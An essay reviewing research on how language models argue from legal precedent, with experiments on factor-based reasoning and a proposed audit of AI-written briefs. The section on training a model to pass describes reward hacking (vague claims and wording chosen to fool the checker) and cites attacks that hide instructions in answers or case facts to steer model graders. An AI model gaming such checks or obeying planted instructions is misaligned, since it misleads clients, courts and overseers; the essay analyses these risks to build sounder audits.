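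Reversing the precedents changed the scores for avoiding invented factors by less than 2.5 percentage points. Most models used fewer factors, and GPT-4o's score for using factors fell from 85.2% to 76.6%. But neither score measures whether the model cited a precedent that its own side had won, which is the main thing the reversal could have tested.

### When the cases have nothing in common

In the impossible test, the current case and the precedent had no factors in common, so the models should have stopped without making an argument. GPT-4o stopped in 26 of 30 attempts, Llama 3 70B stopped in one, and the other three models never stopped. DeepSeek's model included a reminder in its reasoning to stop if there were no common factors, but then listed F6 and F21 as shared by the two cases.

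Zhang and colleagues reviewed all the failures and concluded that the arguments, although the models should not have made them, did not attribute factors to the wrong cases. This is true of a GPT-4o argument they quote, but DeepSeek's argument and the scores contradict it. The three models that never abstained scored between 84.9% and 88.4% for avoiding invented factors. With about 36 factors per set, that is an average of four or five false attributions per argument. Most of the factors the models cited were probably real, but a checker that rejected any argument with an invented factor would have caught many of these arguments.

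If two cases have no factors in common, an argument can claim a similarity only by giving one of them a factor it lacks. A check for invented factors will catch that, but it would have missed arguments like GPT-4o's, which claimed no similarity at all. GPT-4o wrote that the defendant in the current case had used invasive techniques (F22) and deception (F26), and that both supported the plaintiff. Both statements were correct, but they had no connection to the precedent.

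The same thing can happen with the running precedent. Suppose a new case has only two factors: the defendant knew the information was confidential (F21), and the information could be reverse-engineered (F16). The plaintiff's lawyer writes that the earlier plaintiff had an agreement and security measures and won, that this defendant knew the information was confidential, and that the court should therefore rule for her client. She assigns every factor to the correct case, but the precedent doesn't support her argument because the two cases share no factor that favors the plaintiff. To catch this, a checker has to compare the cases with each other as well as the argument with each case.

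Neither score tests the strength of the conclusion. In Case C, an argument could correctly list the agreement, the security measures, the disclosure and the reverse engineering, and then conclude that the court *must* rule for the plaintiff. It would score 100% on both, but its conclusion would be wrong under Horty's models.

Even the correct answer in the impossible test depends on a particular view of precedent. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, the current plaintiff has two factors in its favour, F6 and F22, and none against it. An earlier plaintiff won with two factors against it, F1 and F27, and none in its favour. Because the cases share no factors, the prompt tells the language model to stop, and stopping is the right response. Under the result model of precedent, however, the current plaintiff must win, because it has a stronger case than the earlier plaintiff, who won. The test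 therefore measures whether language models follow HYPO's requirement of a shared factor, not whether the precedent has any force.

A real court is unlikely to rule for a plaintiff with nothing in its favour, and the full-sized cases are odd in other ways. If the current case has 12 of the 26 factors, only 14 remain for two precedents of 12 factors each, so the precedents must share at least 10 factors even though opposite sides won them. The six real trade-secret cases that Bench-Capon and Atkinson compared had three to seven factors each.

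### Adding a reviewer

In *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, Zhang and Ashley (2025) tried to reduce these failures by adding two reviewers, each a language model with its own instructions. A "factor analyst" checks each step of the argument against the lists of factors and can stop the system. An "argument polisher" then looks for missed factors and unclear writing. The original model may revise each step once, and both reviewers then check it again.

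The study tested four models on smaller cases, with four to six factors each, using 90 sets of these cases for each of three situations. In the first, the cases supported an argument. In the second, they had no factors in common. In the third, called mismatched, the defendant had won the precedent assigned to the plaintiff, and the plaintiff had won the one assigned to the defendant.

| | Stopped on mismatched cases, alone | Stopped on mismatched cases, with reviewers | Stopped with no shared factors, alone | Stopped with no shared factors, with reviewers |
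|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 73.3% | 0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 92.2% | 0% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 87.8% | 5.6% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1% | 92.2% | 0% | 42.2% |

Reviewers helped a great deal. Discussion between agents does not explain this by itself, because having one model argue for each side without reviewers hardly increased abstention. Some of the gain could come from extra computation, since the full system may call a model up to 18 times per argument, while a model working alone is called once.

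In Zhang and Ashley's experiment, GPT-4o working alone never stopped, although it had stopped on 86.67% of the impossible sets in the earlier experiment. The instructions may explain much of the difference. The earlier prompt began with an explicit instruction to stop if there were no common factors. Zhang and Ashley's prompt ended with an instruction to state clearly if the model could not make a valid argument for a particular step. They counted an abstention only if the system produced the word "TERMINATE", which this prompt does not mention. A single abstention rate may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the model.

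The prompt's example also contains the error it should prevent. Its current case has factors F1, F4 and F6, the same three as the running precedent. The sample answer adds F12 to the current case and lists F5 as a factor shared with the defendant's precedent. A few lines later, it correctly distinguishes that precedent because the current case lacks F5.

The mismatched sets have a different problem. They have the same structure as the reordered sets in the other experiment, where models were supposed to notice the outcomes and swap the precedents, but here the correct response is to stop. A lawyer with two precedents, one of which her client's side had won, would cite that one rather than stop.

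Even with reviewers, GPT-4o produced an argument for 87% of the sets with no shared factors. The analyst was instructed to count the shared factors and stop if there were none, which a program can do without error by comparing two lists. The analyst also checks whether a claimed difference exists but not which side it helps, so under its rules the defendant in Case A could distinguish the precedent by citing a fact that helps the plaintiff.

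Reviewers helped less on sets that did support an argument. Every method scored above 98% for avoiding invented factors. Reviewers raised the share of factors that GPT-4o-mini used from 76.6% to 88.6%, and the other models improved by 1 to 7 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini had used only 42.5% in the experiment with larger cases and a tighter length limit, so results from short lists may not carry over to complicated disputes.

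### Which distinctions matter

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* tested how well models could apply CATO's hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that applies the definitions of distinctions, emphasising and downplaying, and used it to compute the answers to three tasks. Each task had 253 instances, each comparing a current case and a precedent that had four factors each.

In the first task, models had to list all the distinctions. In the second, they received the hierarchy and one distinction, and had to decide whether a lawyer could emphasise it and whether her opponent could downplay it. In the third, they had to find every *significant* distinction, meaning one that a lawyer can emphasise and her opponent cannot downplay.

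| | Listing distinctions | Role of one distinction | All significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 100% | 30.0% | 0% |

The example used earlier to define a distinction also illustrates the third task. The plaintiff in the precedent had no security measures and lost, and the only distinction is that the new defendant knew the information was confidential (F21). F21 is evidence that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, which supports a confidential relationship. The plaintiff in the precedent had no factors in its favour, so nothing there supports either point. F21 is therefore the answer to the third task, because the new plaintiff can emphasise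 it and the defendant cannot downplay it by pointing to something comparable in the precedent.

Mistakes are easy to make in a harder instance, where the defendant again won the precedent but there are four distinctions. Only the precedent has F11 (the information was about customers and suppliers) and F27 (the plaintiff disclosed it in a public forum). Only the new case has F15 (a unique product) and F18 (the defendant's product was identical).

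F27 suggests that the earlier plaintiff made little effort to keep its secret. The new plaintiff disclosed its information in negotiations (F1), which suggests the same thing, so the defendant can downplay F27. F18 supports the plaintiff on both use of the information and improper means. No factor in the precedent supports the plaintiff on use, so the new plaintiff can emphasise F18 there. But the precedent also involved invasive techniques (F22), which support a finding of improper means, so the defendant can downplay F18. Because the defendant can downplay both distinctions, neither is significant. The answer from the model gpt-oss-120b left out the link from F22 to improper means and listed F18 as significant, which made the whole answer wrong.

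The scoring partly explains the low results on this task. An answer counts as correct only if it contains every significant distinction and nothing else. A model that finds three out of four therefore scores the same as one that finds none, although its answer would be much more useful to a lawyer.

But this can't be the whole explanation. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions. If GPT-5 judged each one correctly 92.1% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right about 52% of the time (0.921<sup>8</sup>), but it scored only 23.3%. Zhang and colleagues generated separate cases for each task, so those in the third task may have been harder. The models may also have made more mistakes in a long analysis, or consistently applied one of the rules differently from the program.

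A different reading would be understandable, because the published definitions don't quite agree. Under the instructions given to the models, an opponent can downplay a distinction if the *other* case has alternative support for the same concern. In the explanation of the short example, the alternative support has to be in the *current* case, even though that is where F21 appears. Both versions give the same answer in that example, but they wouldn't always. If the current plaintiff had a second factor supporting notice of confidentiality, the defendant could downplay F21 under the explanation's version, even though the second factor makes the precedent even less similar.

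Zhang and colleagues also describe the second task as requiring two answers, one on emphasising and one on downplaying, but their prompt contains only one question, whether the distinction is significant. This mismatch affects how to interpret Qwen3's 30.0% without reasoning, since random guessing on a yes-or-no question would average 50%.

Reasoning helped Qwen3, whose scores rose from 30.0% to 78.7% on the second task and from zero to 34.0% on the third. But models tended to write more reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones, which is the pattern the study's title refers to. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. Harder instances probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning causes mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens when it was wrong.

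The perfect scores on the first task may matter more for a checker than the poor scores on the third, because listing the distinctions is enough to test a "must" claim under the result model. The significance of a distinction affects how persuasive an analogy is, but it doesn't change the result of that test.

All of these models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The scores are evidence of where those models made errors, but they don't measure what current models can do.

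### Leaving the rules to a program

In these experiments, the models had to apply the rules by reasoning in words. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a model could instead write a program to apply them. Writing one would be a natural solution, since the rules are exact and the researchers' own program already computes the answers. A model that wrote the program correctly once could reuse it for every later case. The program could still contain a wrong rule, but people can inspect and test a short program more easily than thousands of words of reasoning about each pair of cases.

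*Machina Pauliana* (2026) describes a program that divides the work in this way to determine whether a contested transaction is avoidable under Dutch insolvency law. An insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar helped develop the rules, which are written in Catala, a programming language that lets lawyers and programmers work together. Some elements, such as whether the transaction harmed creditors and whether the parties had the required knowledge, depend heavily on past cases. The program treats these as yes-or-no inputs, which language models supply after retrieving relevant cases.

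Under this arrangement, a model cannot misapply the written rules, but it can still give the program a wrong input, for example by leaving out reverse engineering in Case C.

In *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation*, Ashley (2026) calls the older knowledge-based programs "passé" but thinks their argument schemes remain useful. An argument scheme is a template for a type of argument, such as citing a precedent or distinguishing one. Researchers can put the template into a prompt, as in both experiments with three-step arguments, or build a hybrid that combines a language model with parts of the older programs.

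His group has also used language models to estimate the *magnitude* of a factor, or how strongly it applies. All the scores described so far treat a factor as either present or absent, so an AI's scores would not drop if it wrote that a company with a vault and one with a desk drawer took "equally strict" precautions. A checker that used magnitudes could flag the exaggeration.

Magnitudes also make the rules more complicated. Bench-Capon and Atkinson built a CATO-style program with magnitudes and concluded, in *Lessons From Implementing Factors with Magnitude*, that they allow more varied styles of argument. But the program needed thresholds and weights as well as a simple ranking of values. Each threshold and weight is another legal judgment that someone has to make and justify. A model's estimate that security was "strong" is also harder to verify than a finding that it existed.

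### How past cases sway a model's decision

The Pittsburgh experiments examine the arguments models write. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, instead tested what makes a model favour one outcome, using seven models from 2026. The models decided requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims under nine paraphrased company and government policies. All 65 requests were close calls, and each appeared with three past cases almost identical to it. The researchers could then change the recorded decisions without changing the facts, or the facts without changing the decisions.

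In one request, an Airbnb guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. Given no past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in three of six attempts. Given three weaker claims that had been denied, such as one in which the guests had left the tap running, it never approved the request. When the same three claims were marked as approved, it approved the request every time.

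Across all the requests, DeepSeek's approval rates followed this pattern:

| | Past cases marked approved | No decision shown | Past cases marked denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past claims stronger than the request | 40.0% | 34.6% | 6.4% |
| Past claims weaker than the request | 76.7% | 58.5% | 32.1% |

Without any past cases, it approved 51.5%.

If these past decisions were binding precedents, the result model would give a definite answer in two of the six cells. The claim would have to succeed if weaker claims had succeeded, and fail if stronger claims had failed. The result model applies only approximately, since some past claims depended on a different part of the policy. DeepSeek's approval rate moved in the right direction in both cells, to 76.7% and 6.4%. But DeepSeek also approved far fewer requests after seeing weaker claims denied, even though those denials should not count against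 a stronger claim.

The effect in the middle column is harder to justify. A past case with no recorded decision has no authority, yet stronger claims in the past case made DeepSeek less likely to approve the current request, and weaker claims made it more likely. The other six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, showed the same effect, with differences of 13 to 41 percentage points. Yao and colleagues suggest that a strong past claim may raise the model's standard for approval or may draw attention to what the current request lacks. Their results don't favour either explanation.

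The effect of recorded decisions varied more between models. Changing them from denied to approved raised approvals by 39.1 points for DeepSeek, 28.2 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23.3 for GPT-6 Luna and 11.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The researchers found no such increase for the largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. But an average near zero can include opposite effects on individual requests. Marking a second set of past cases as approved made Opus approve 11 requests more often and 20 less often.

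Telling DeepSeek to ignore the recorded decisions reduced their effect from 39.0 points to 29.1. A warning that the records might be wrong reduced it to 21.8. The researchers also used a keyword search to select past cases from a database, as a legal research tool might. When they reversed every decision in the database, DeepSeek's decisions shifted by 24.9 points towards the false records.

Correctly decided past cases could also make the models' answers worse. Three people, working only from the written policies, had agreed on answers to 39 of the requests. GPT-6.1 Sol matched these answers 94.9% of the time without past cases. Adding retrieved cases with the correct decisions lowered its agreement by 15.4 percentage points and Opus's by 19.7.

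These results do not show how the models would treat binding precedent. Yao and colleagues told the models to apply the written policy, so a model that ignored past decisions was following its instructions. A court that ignored a binding decision would be making a legal error. The large models' apparent indifference to past decisions could therefore be useful in a refund department but a problem in court.

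The study also suggests why a checker shouldn't rely only on a model's stated reasons. After seeing weaker claims marked as approved, DeepSeek wrote that the hot water was an advertised amenity that did not work, but after seeing stronger claims with no decisions shown, it called the same problem a minor inconvenience. Both published explanations refer to the policy but not to the past cases that had changed the answer.

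An auditor could test legal arguments with a similar swap, by reversing the outcome of the running precedent so that the defendant won because of the disclosure in negotiations. In Case A, the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential (F21) would now distinguish the case from the precedent, and the court could rule either way. In Case C, which was open before, the defendant would have to win. A model that wrote that the plaintiff must win either case would not be following the reversed precedent.

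## An audit worked through, and the unsound arguments it would pass

A court or law firm could audit an AI-written brief by combining the formal models with the citation checks. The brief below argues Case C for the plaintiff. Both the brief and the dispute are invented.

> The earlier court ruled for the plaintiff because the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement, although the plaintiff had explained its process during negotiations. This defendant signed one too, and both plaintiffs locked their plans away. The precedent therefore compels judgment for the plaintiff. A competitor could learn the process by studying the product, but that makes no difference, because firms would stop licensing their processes if rivals could escape a promise of secrecy so easily.

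### Auditing the brief for Case C

The brief passes the citation checks because everything in it about the precedent is true. A language model then extracts what the AI claimed about each case. Another reader, who has not seen the brief, takes the factors from the earlier judgment and from the court record in the new case.

| | In the brief | In the judgment and court record |
|---|---|---|
| Factors in the precedent | F4, F6, F1 | F4, F6, F1 |
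| Reason for the earlier outcome | F4 | F4 |
| Factors in Case C | F4, F6, F16 | F4, F6, F1, F16 |

The AI didn't mention that this plaintiff also disclosed its process in negotiations (F1). That omission is harmless here because the earlier court ranked the agreement above the disclosure. A program then tests whether the outcome is forced. Because of reverse engineering (F16), judgment for the plaintiff is permitted but not required, so the audit marks "compels" as too strong.

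Reverse engineering is also a significant distinction, at least if the program compares cases at the level of CATO's intermediate concerns. The AI replied to it with a claim about how firms behave, but cited no authority for that claim. The search for contrary decisions finds none in this small case base.

A lawyer then considers three questions. Could someone work out the process from the product? Would this court treat the earlier ruling as a strict rule, which would make "compels" correct? Would firms stop licensing? If she agrees with the audit, she can change "compels" to "supports" and add that no court has yet weighed an agreement against reverse engineering.

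### Which steps exist

The assembled audit is a proposal, but researchers have built several of its parts.

| Step | State of the work |
|---|---|
| Check the citations | Working software, with the error rates already described |
| Extract the claims about each case | Partly built: models can list the factors an argument attributes to a case, but recording the strength of each claim is a proposal |
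| Ascribe factors to the cases | Built for research, and unreliable enough to need review |
| Compute required, permitted or barred | Built, and exact once the factors are right |
| Compare the result with the strength claimed | Proposal, though it only needs a lookup |
| Check that the brief answers significant distinctions | A program can find the distinctions; matching them to replies in a brief is a proposal |
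| Search for omitted contrary cases | Ordinary legal search exists; searching by factors and reasons is a proposal |
| Send doubtful points to a lawyer | Proposal |

Claim extraction is difficult. In *CAF-Gen*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) used one language model to turn persuasive essays into formal argument structures and another to review the results. The system kept 99.1% of the links that human annotators had marked between statements, but only 67.1% of the links in its output matched theirs. Some of the extra links may be valid ones the annotators missed. In a legal audit, though, an invented link would attribute an argument to a lawyer who never made it. The claims and premises in the essays were also already marked, unlike those in briefs.

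*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes the closest design for a whole system. A language model translates statutes and precedents into a formal language based on Catala, and a small separate program checks the translation for conflicts and category errors. Anything that fails goes back to the model. The results are then guaranteed to follow from the rules *as translated*. A translation that leaves out reverse engineering can still be free of conflicts, so the guarantee would not protect the defendant in Case C.

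*Falkor-IRAC* (2026) describes a simpler check in a system for Indian law. Its verifier blocks an answer if a graph of legal materials contains no path that supports it. This might not stop the brief for Case C, because the precedent provides a path from a signed agreement to judgment for a plaintiff. The check lacks a comparison with the facts that weigh the other way.

Referring doubts to a person is the least studied step. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, proposes a similar safeguard for law exams. It lists as untested the safeguard's main weakness, which is that examiners might not correct a model that is confidently wrong.

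### Redescribing a fact

Suppose that, in the dispute where the defendant never signed an agreement, the plaintiff's plans were stamped "confidential" and the defendant wrote back, "Thanks, received." An AI writes that the defendant "accepted the plaintiff's confidentiality terms". If the audit counts this as an agreement (F4), the dispute has exactly the same factors as Case A, and the plaintiff must win.

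Factor ascription should catch the change, because the record contains a stamp and an acknowledgement but no promise. It may fail if the model ascribing factors is as loose with legal concepts as the model that wrote the brief. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) found that model graders were more lenient than lawyers when checking whether AI-written reasoning covered the issues in a case, and sometimes accepted a similar but legally different concept. The two lawyers agreed closely with each other, scoring 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. Google's small Gemma 3 models agreed with the lawyers much less, scoring 0.53 for the 12-billion-parameter version and 0.20 for the 4-billion one.

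Some redescriptions are also arguable. Whether a reply to a stamped document can amount to a promise is a question of contract law, and the answer may depend on what the parties had said before. In such cases, the audit should report that the plaintiff must win *if* the reply was an agreement, and leave the lawyer to decide whether it was.

### Leaving out a contrary precedent

Suppose a binding court has already decided a case with the same factors as Case C, except that the plaintiff had also told several outsiders about its process (F10). The defendant won because others could reverse-engineer the product. That decision ranks reverse engineering above the agreement and the security measures together, so the *defendant* must win Case C. An AI that omits the decision can write a brief that describes the cited precedent accurately but wrongly concludes that the plaintiff should win.

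If the court had relied on the disclosures to outsiders as well as reverse engineering, Case C would remain open, because this plaintiff told no outsiders. The audit therefore needs to find the omitted case and then identify the court's reason.

American lawyers have a duty to disclose some decisions of this kind. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, which states have adopted with variations, a lawyer must not knowingly fail to tell the court about authority in the controlling jurisdiction that is directly adverse to her client's position, if the other side hasn't disclosed it. She may still argue that the decision is distinguishable or wrong. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the State Bar of California has proposed adding a duty to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, but that duty wouldn't help with a case that nobody cited.

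The duty depends on what the lawyer knows, so running the audit may trigger it. Once the search turns up the adverse decision, she can no longer file the brief unaware of it.

A program could look for adverse authority by adapting Canavotto's test for conflicting precedents. It would list every decision in which the other side won because a reason also present in the new case outweighed the factors that the brief relies on. That list would include the decision about reverse engineering, but also decisions that the duty doesn't cover, such as ones from other states, so the program would also have to filter by court.

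The larger difficulty is that nobody has ascribed factors to most judgments, so in practice the search has to start from their wording. *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark for help with writing briefs, tested searches of this kind. A legally trained author reviewed 40 searches in which no method had found the case that the original brief cited. The two best methods nearly always found something on the right topic, and in two searches both found cases that a lawyer could plausibly have cited instead. Another case on the same topic is often good enough for a lawyer who needs support, but it doesn't help an auditor, who has to find the one decision that defeats the brief.

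A search can also return decisions that are no longer good law. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that appeal courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. Partly for this reason, the tool it describes searches defenders' own briefs and internal guidance instead of all case law. An audit for omitted authority can't limit its search this way, because it may need a decision the office has never used. It would have to search widely and check the later history of every decision it finds.

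### Weak arguments and false premises on open questions

After the lawyer replaces "compels" with "supports", the brief for Case C makes a claim of the right strength. She could then delete the point about licensing and write that the plaintiff should win because it is the smaller company. The formal test would give the same result, because it compares only factors.

Precedent alone can't supply the missing standard. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) explains that when earlier cases support several answers equally, judges choose among them by considering justice, equity, policy or principle. The audit can require a reply to every significant distinction and require that the reply cite something. Neither requirement measures the reply's quality, so a lawyer has to judge that.

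Heydari and Leowald accept a similar limit. For questions with no determinate answer, their system would certify only that an argument covers every required stage and that its steps follow from one another. They expect such questions to become rarer as courts decide more cases. In their example, a court has held that a moped is a "vehicle" banned from a park because its speed endangers pedestrians, so a fast motor scooter must count as one too. They also mention an ambulance, whose emergency purpose no court has weighed. The ambulance is a reason to doubt that open questions will become rarer quickly, because new disputes keep bringing facts that no earlier court had to consider.

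The original reply in the brief may also be false. Firms might keep licensing their processes and charge more. None of the formal models takes such a claim as an input. The audit can flag a policy premise that has no source and require one, but the source could be a judgment. Judges make assumptions about how businesses behave, and a citation check would confirm only that a judge had written the sentence, so someone still has to look at the economic evidence.

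### Choosing a convenient holding

Widening the holding can also make "compels" look right in Case C. Suppose the earlier judgment contains the sentence, "A party that promises secrecy cannot complain that the information was not secret." The AI quotes it exactly and calls it the holding. On that reading, the agreement defeats every argument that the process wasn't a trade secret, including one based on reverse engineering.

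The check for proposition support should catch this, because the earlier court had to rule only on a disclosure in negotiations, and its broader remark is arguably dicta. But the quotation is accurate and on topic, and Verma found that models often accept a passage just because its topic matches. Courts also use different tests for what counts as a holding, so the AI's reading might be correct in some courts.

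A narrow reading of the earlier court's reason can also favour one side. In Case B the plaintiff does better if the earlier court relied on the agreement alone than if it also relied on the locked plans. The audit can reliably guard against this by resolving doubts about the earlier reason against the side that claims the court *must* rule for it, but only if the auditor notices the doubt. A person or model that has just read a confident account of the holding may miss it, so it is better to extract the reason from the judgment before reading the brief. Nagl cites evidence that human graders drift towards a grade they have already seen, and seeing the brief's reading of a judgment could influence an auditor in the same way.

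### Reasons that did not produce the conclusion

An AI may also reach its conclusion first and attach a precedent afterwards. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested for this by changing the legal authority while keeping the facts the same. For example, they asked whether the facts violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether they violated Article 3, which prohibits torture. Across their tests, seven open models named the authority they had been asked about in 66.7% to 100% of answers. But when six of the models were tested on Articles 8 and 3, the verdict changed in only 31.0% to 58.6% of cases. Some of those changes may reflect instability rather than the change of article, because rewording the question without changing the article altered 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts in the five models tested.

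An unchanged verdict isn't always a mistake, since facts can violate both articles or neither. The study's lowest figures, 0% to 21.7%, are even weaker evidence. They come from a test in which the researchers replaced a precedent's name in a US judgment with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text alone. That text still described the law, so a careful reader would usually give the same answer. Each comparison also used only about 30 cases.

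*Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) tested a more direct change by telling models not to cite anything. The share of GPT-4o-mini's answers that cited a legal article fell from 89.7% to 4.9%, while its accuracy rose from 37.1% to 38.0%. For a Gemma model, the share fell from 70.7% to 5.3% and accuracy barely changed, from 71.3% to 71.5%. The models may still have used legal knowledge that they didn't write down, but writing the citation wasn't helping them find the answer.

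AI agents can also make legal errors on the way to a correct answer. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a model judge with checklists to examine the full working of 18 agents on questions of Chinese law. On average, 68% of the correct answers to objective questions had at least one substantive legal error in the working. The rate is probably lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers kept only closed questions that six other models had failed on every attempt.

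For a brief, it may not matter how the AI arrived at its argument. Human lawyers start from the side that hired them and look for reasons afterwards, and a court judges those reasons on their merits. The process matters much more when the AI makes the decision, or when someone wants to predict what it will do in the next case. No step that reads only the finished text can detect the problem. An auditor with access to the model could reverse the precedent's outcome, as suggested earlier, but a model that reacts properly in one test may still ignore the precedent in another case.

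### Training a model to pass

Developers could also use the audit to train the model that writes the briefs. Heydari and Leowald propose this for their own system. The model would receive a reward when the formal checker accepts its work, much as AI systems learn mathematics from programs that check proofs.

In Case C the first effect would be good, because an argument that says "compels" fails and one that says "supports" passes. But the easiest way to pass is to claim very little. "The court may rule for the plaintiff" is correct in Cases A, B and C and in the dispute without an agreement. A model that wrote this every time would pass all four audits but serve its client badly in Case A, where the court must rule for the plaintiff. The reward should therefore also penalise claims that are weaker than the precedents allow.

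With that gap closed, the model has more to gain from misleading the parts of the audit that read prose. No choice of words will change the result of the set comparison, but it may change what the extraction step records. An AI could write that the precedent "leaves no principled basis for any other result". A judge would understand this as "must", while the extraction step might classify it as "supports". Suppose such a sentence gets through 5% of the time. If the AI drafts ten versions and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

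1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40.

Training then reinforces whichever wording worked. Taking the factors from the court record protects that part of the audit, unless the same AI also drafted the witness statements.

Some evidence suggests that tuning to a checker produces this kind of narrow success. Nagl reports earlier work in which prompts tuned to satisfy a strict model grader of law exams overfitted to that grader, while prompts tuned to a lenient one transferred better to others. More direct manipulation is also possible. In one study Nagl cites, attacks that hid instructions in an answer succeeded 56.9% of the time against model graders that used rubrics. Sadhu and colleagues added a fake "registry note" to the facts of a case, with instructions to reach a particular verdict. Five models gave that verdict 73.3% to 96.4% of the time, although they would have reached some of those verdicts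 anyway.

The choice of training data can hide such problems. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests reward models, which score answers during training, on pairs of legal answers. A rule or a language model first picks the better answer, and the benchmark keeps the pair only if a human annotator agrees. This removes many wrong labels, but also the disputed comparisons, where an automatic scorer is most likely to be wrong. It would be safer to audit the trained model with a different extraction model from the one used in training. Lawyers should also read a sample of the briefs that passed, since a successful deception produces no warning.

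### How advocates sway model judges

Parts of the audit need a model to exercise judgment, such as deciding whether a reply answers a distinction. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much such judgments depend on which model wrote the argument. They took 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side, and 20 model configurations acted as judges. Each advocate model appeared at random on either side of a case, so a judge unaffected by the quality of the advocacy should have favoured each one about half the time.

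Averaged over all pairings, the more persuasive advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

This isn't necessarily a fault, because the judges in the real appeals disagreed and a good judge should respond to good arguments. Some of the effect came from substance. Advocates that had seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments beat copies of themselves that hadn't in all eight match-ups, though usually by small margins. But the model judges only partly agreed with two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments. The models and both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, but the models consistently put GPT-4o last and neither graduate did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so they don't provide a firm standard either.

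The order of the arguments also affected the verdicts, which is harder to excuse. When Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the two sides in the opposite order, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of them, depending on the judge. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the highest rate and was apparently choosing almost at random, although it had looked like one of the hardest judges to persuade.

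An audit usually involves reading one side's brief, and Suttle and Lillis also tested that situation. They asked each judge model to decide without arguments, then asked again with a single argument for the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its answer in 7% of trials, and Qwen3-32B with reasoning did so in 93%, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Giving the auditing model a list of specific questions instead of asking whether the brief is convincing would also help, as would showing it the defendant's reply if there is one.

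### Experts, rubrics and debates

Other ways to assess legal reasoning don't need factors at all, and their strengths differ from those of the formal audit.

| Method | Most likely to catch | Most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal audit | Claims stronger than the precedents allow, unanswered distinctions | Weak arguments on open questions, false premises |
| Expert marking | Poor application of law to facts, bad policy arguments | Details that the expert doesn't look up |
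| Model grading with a rubric | Missing points that the rubric's author expected | Serious errors that the rubric doesn't cover |
| Debate between models | Weaknesses that an opponent has a reason to raise | Errors that both sides share |

Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had seven members of a law faculty mark 189 answers by GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus. The average mark was 25.6 out of 100, just above the 25 below which a human candidate fails outright. All three models are now old, so the marks are more useful as evidence about the method. The experts commented on 104 answers, and roughly three in ten of these comments criticised how the models applied the law to the facts. Giving the models the relevant statutes reduced such complaints only slightly. Comparing sets of factors would not have revealed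 this weakness.

The same study suggests that expert marking can miss false references. A law graduate separately checked every statute and precedent that the models mentioned and found 539 false references in o3's answers. The experts' comments mentioned invented sources in those answers seven times. Comments were optional, so the experts may have noticed more than they wrote down. Still, a person reading for quality won't necessarily look up each authority, whereas software such as the agent built by Liu and colleagues does so routinely.

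Experts also disagree about quality. Nagl describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 scripts on an 18-point scale. The highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average.

A rubric lists in advance what a good answer should contain, which makes the standard explicit and lets a model apply it at little expense. On individual criteria, models can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional tasks, GPT-4.1's average kappa with two experts was 0.605, and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.589. *LexRubric* (2026) also found that a model judge and three legal experts agreed closely when ranking models.

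But agreement on the criteria doesn't guarantee a sound overall mark. Nagl cites a Polish study of three AI-written judgments from a professional exam. The official committee failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An AI model grading with the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90. A brief that wrongly uses "compels" could score just as high if the rubric rewards citing the precedent, stating its facts and mentioning the distinction, but has no item for the strength of the conclusion. Such an item is easy to add, but deciding whether the brief satisfies it requires the formal test or a lawyer's equivalent.

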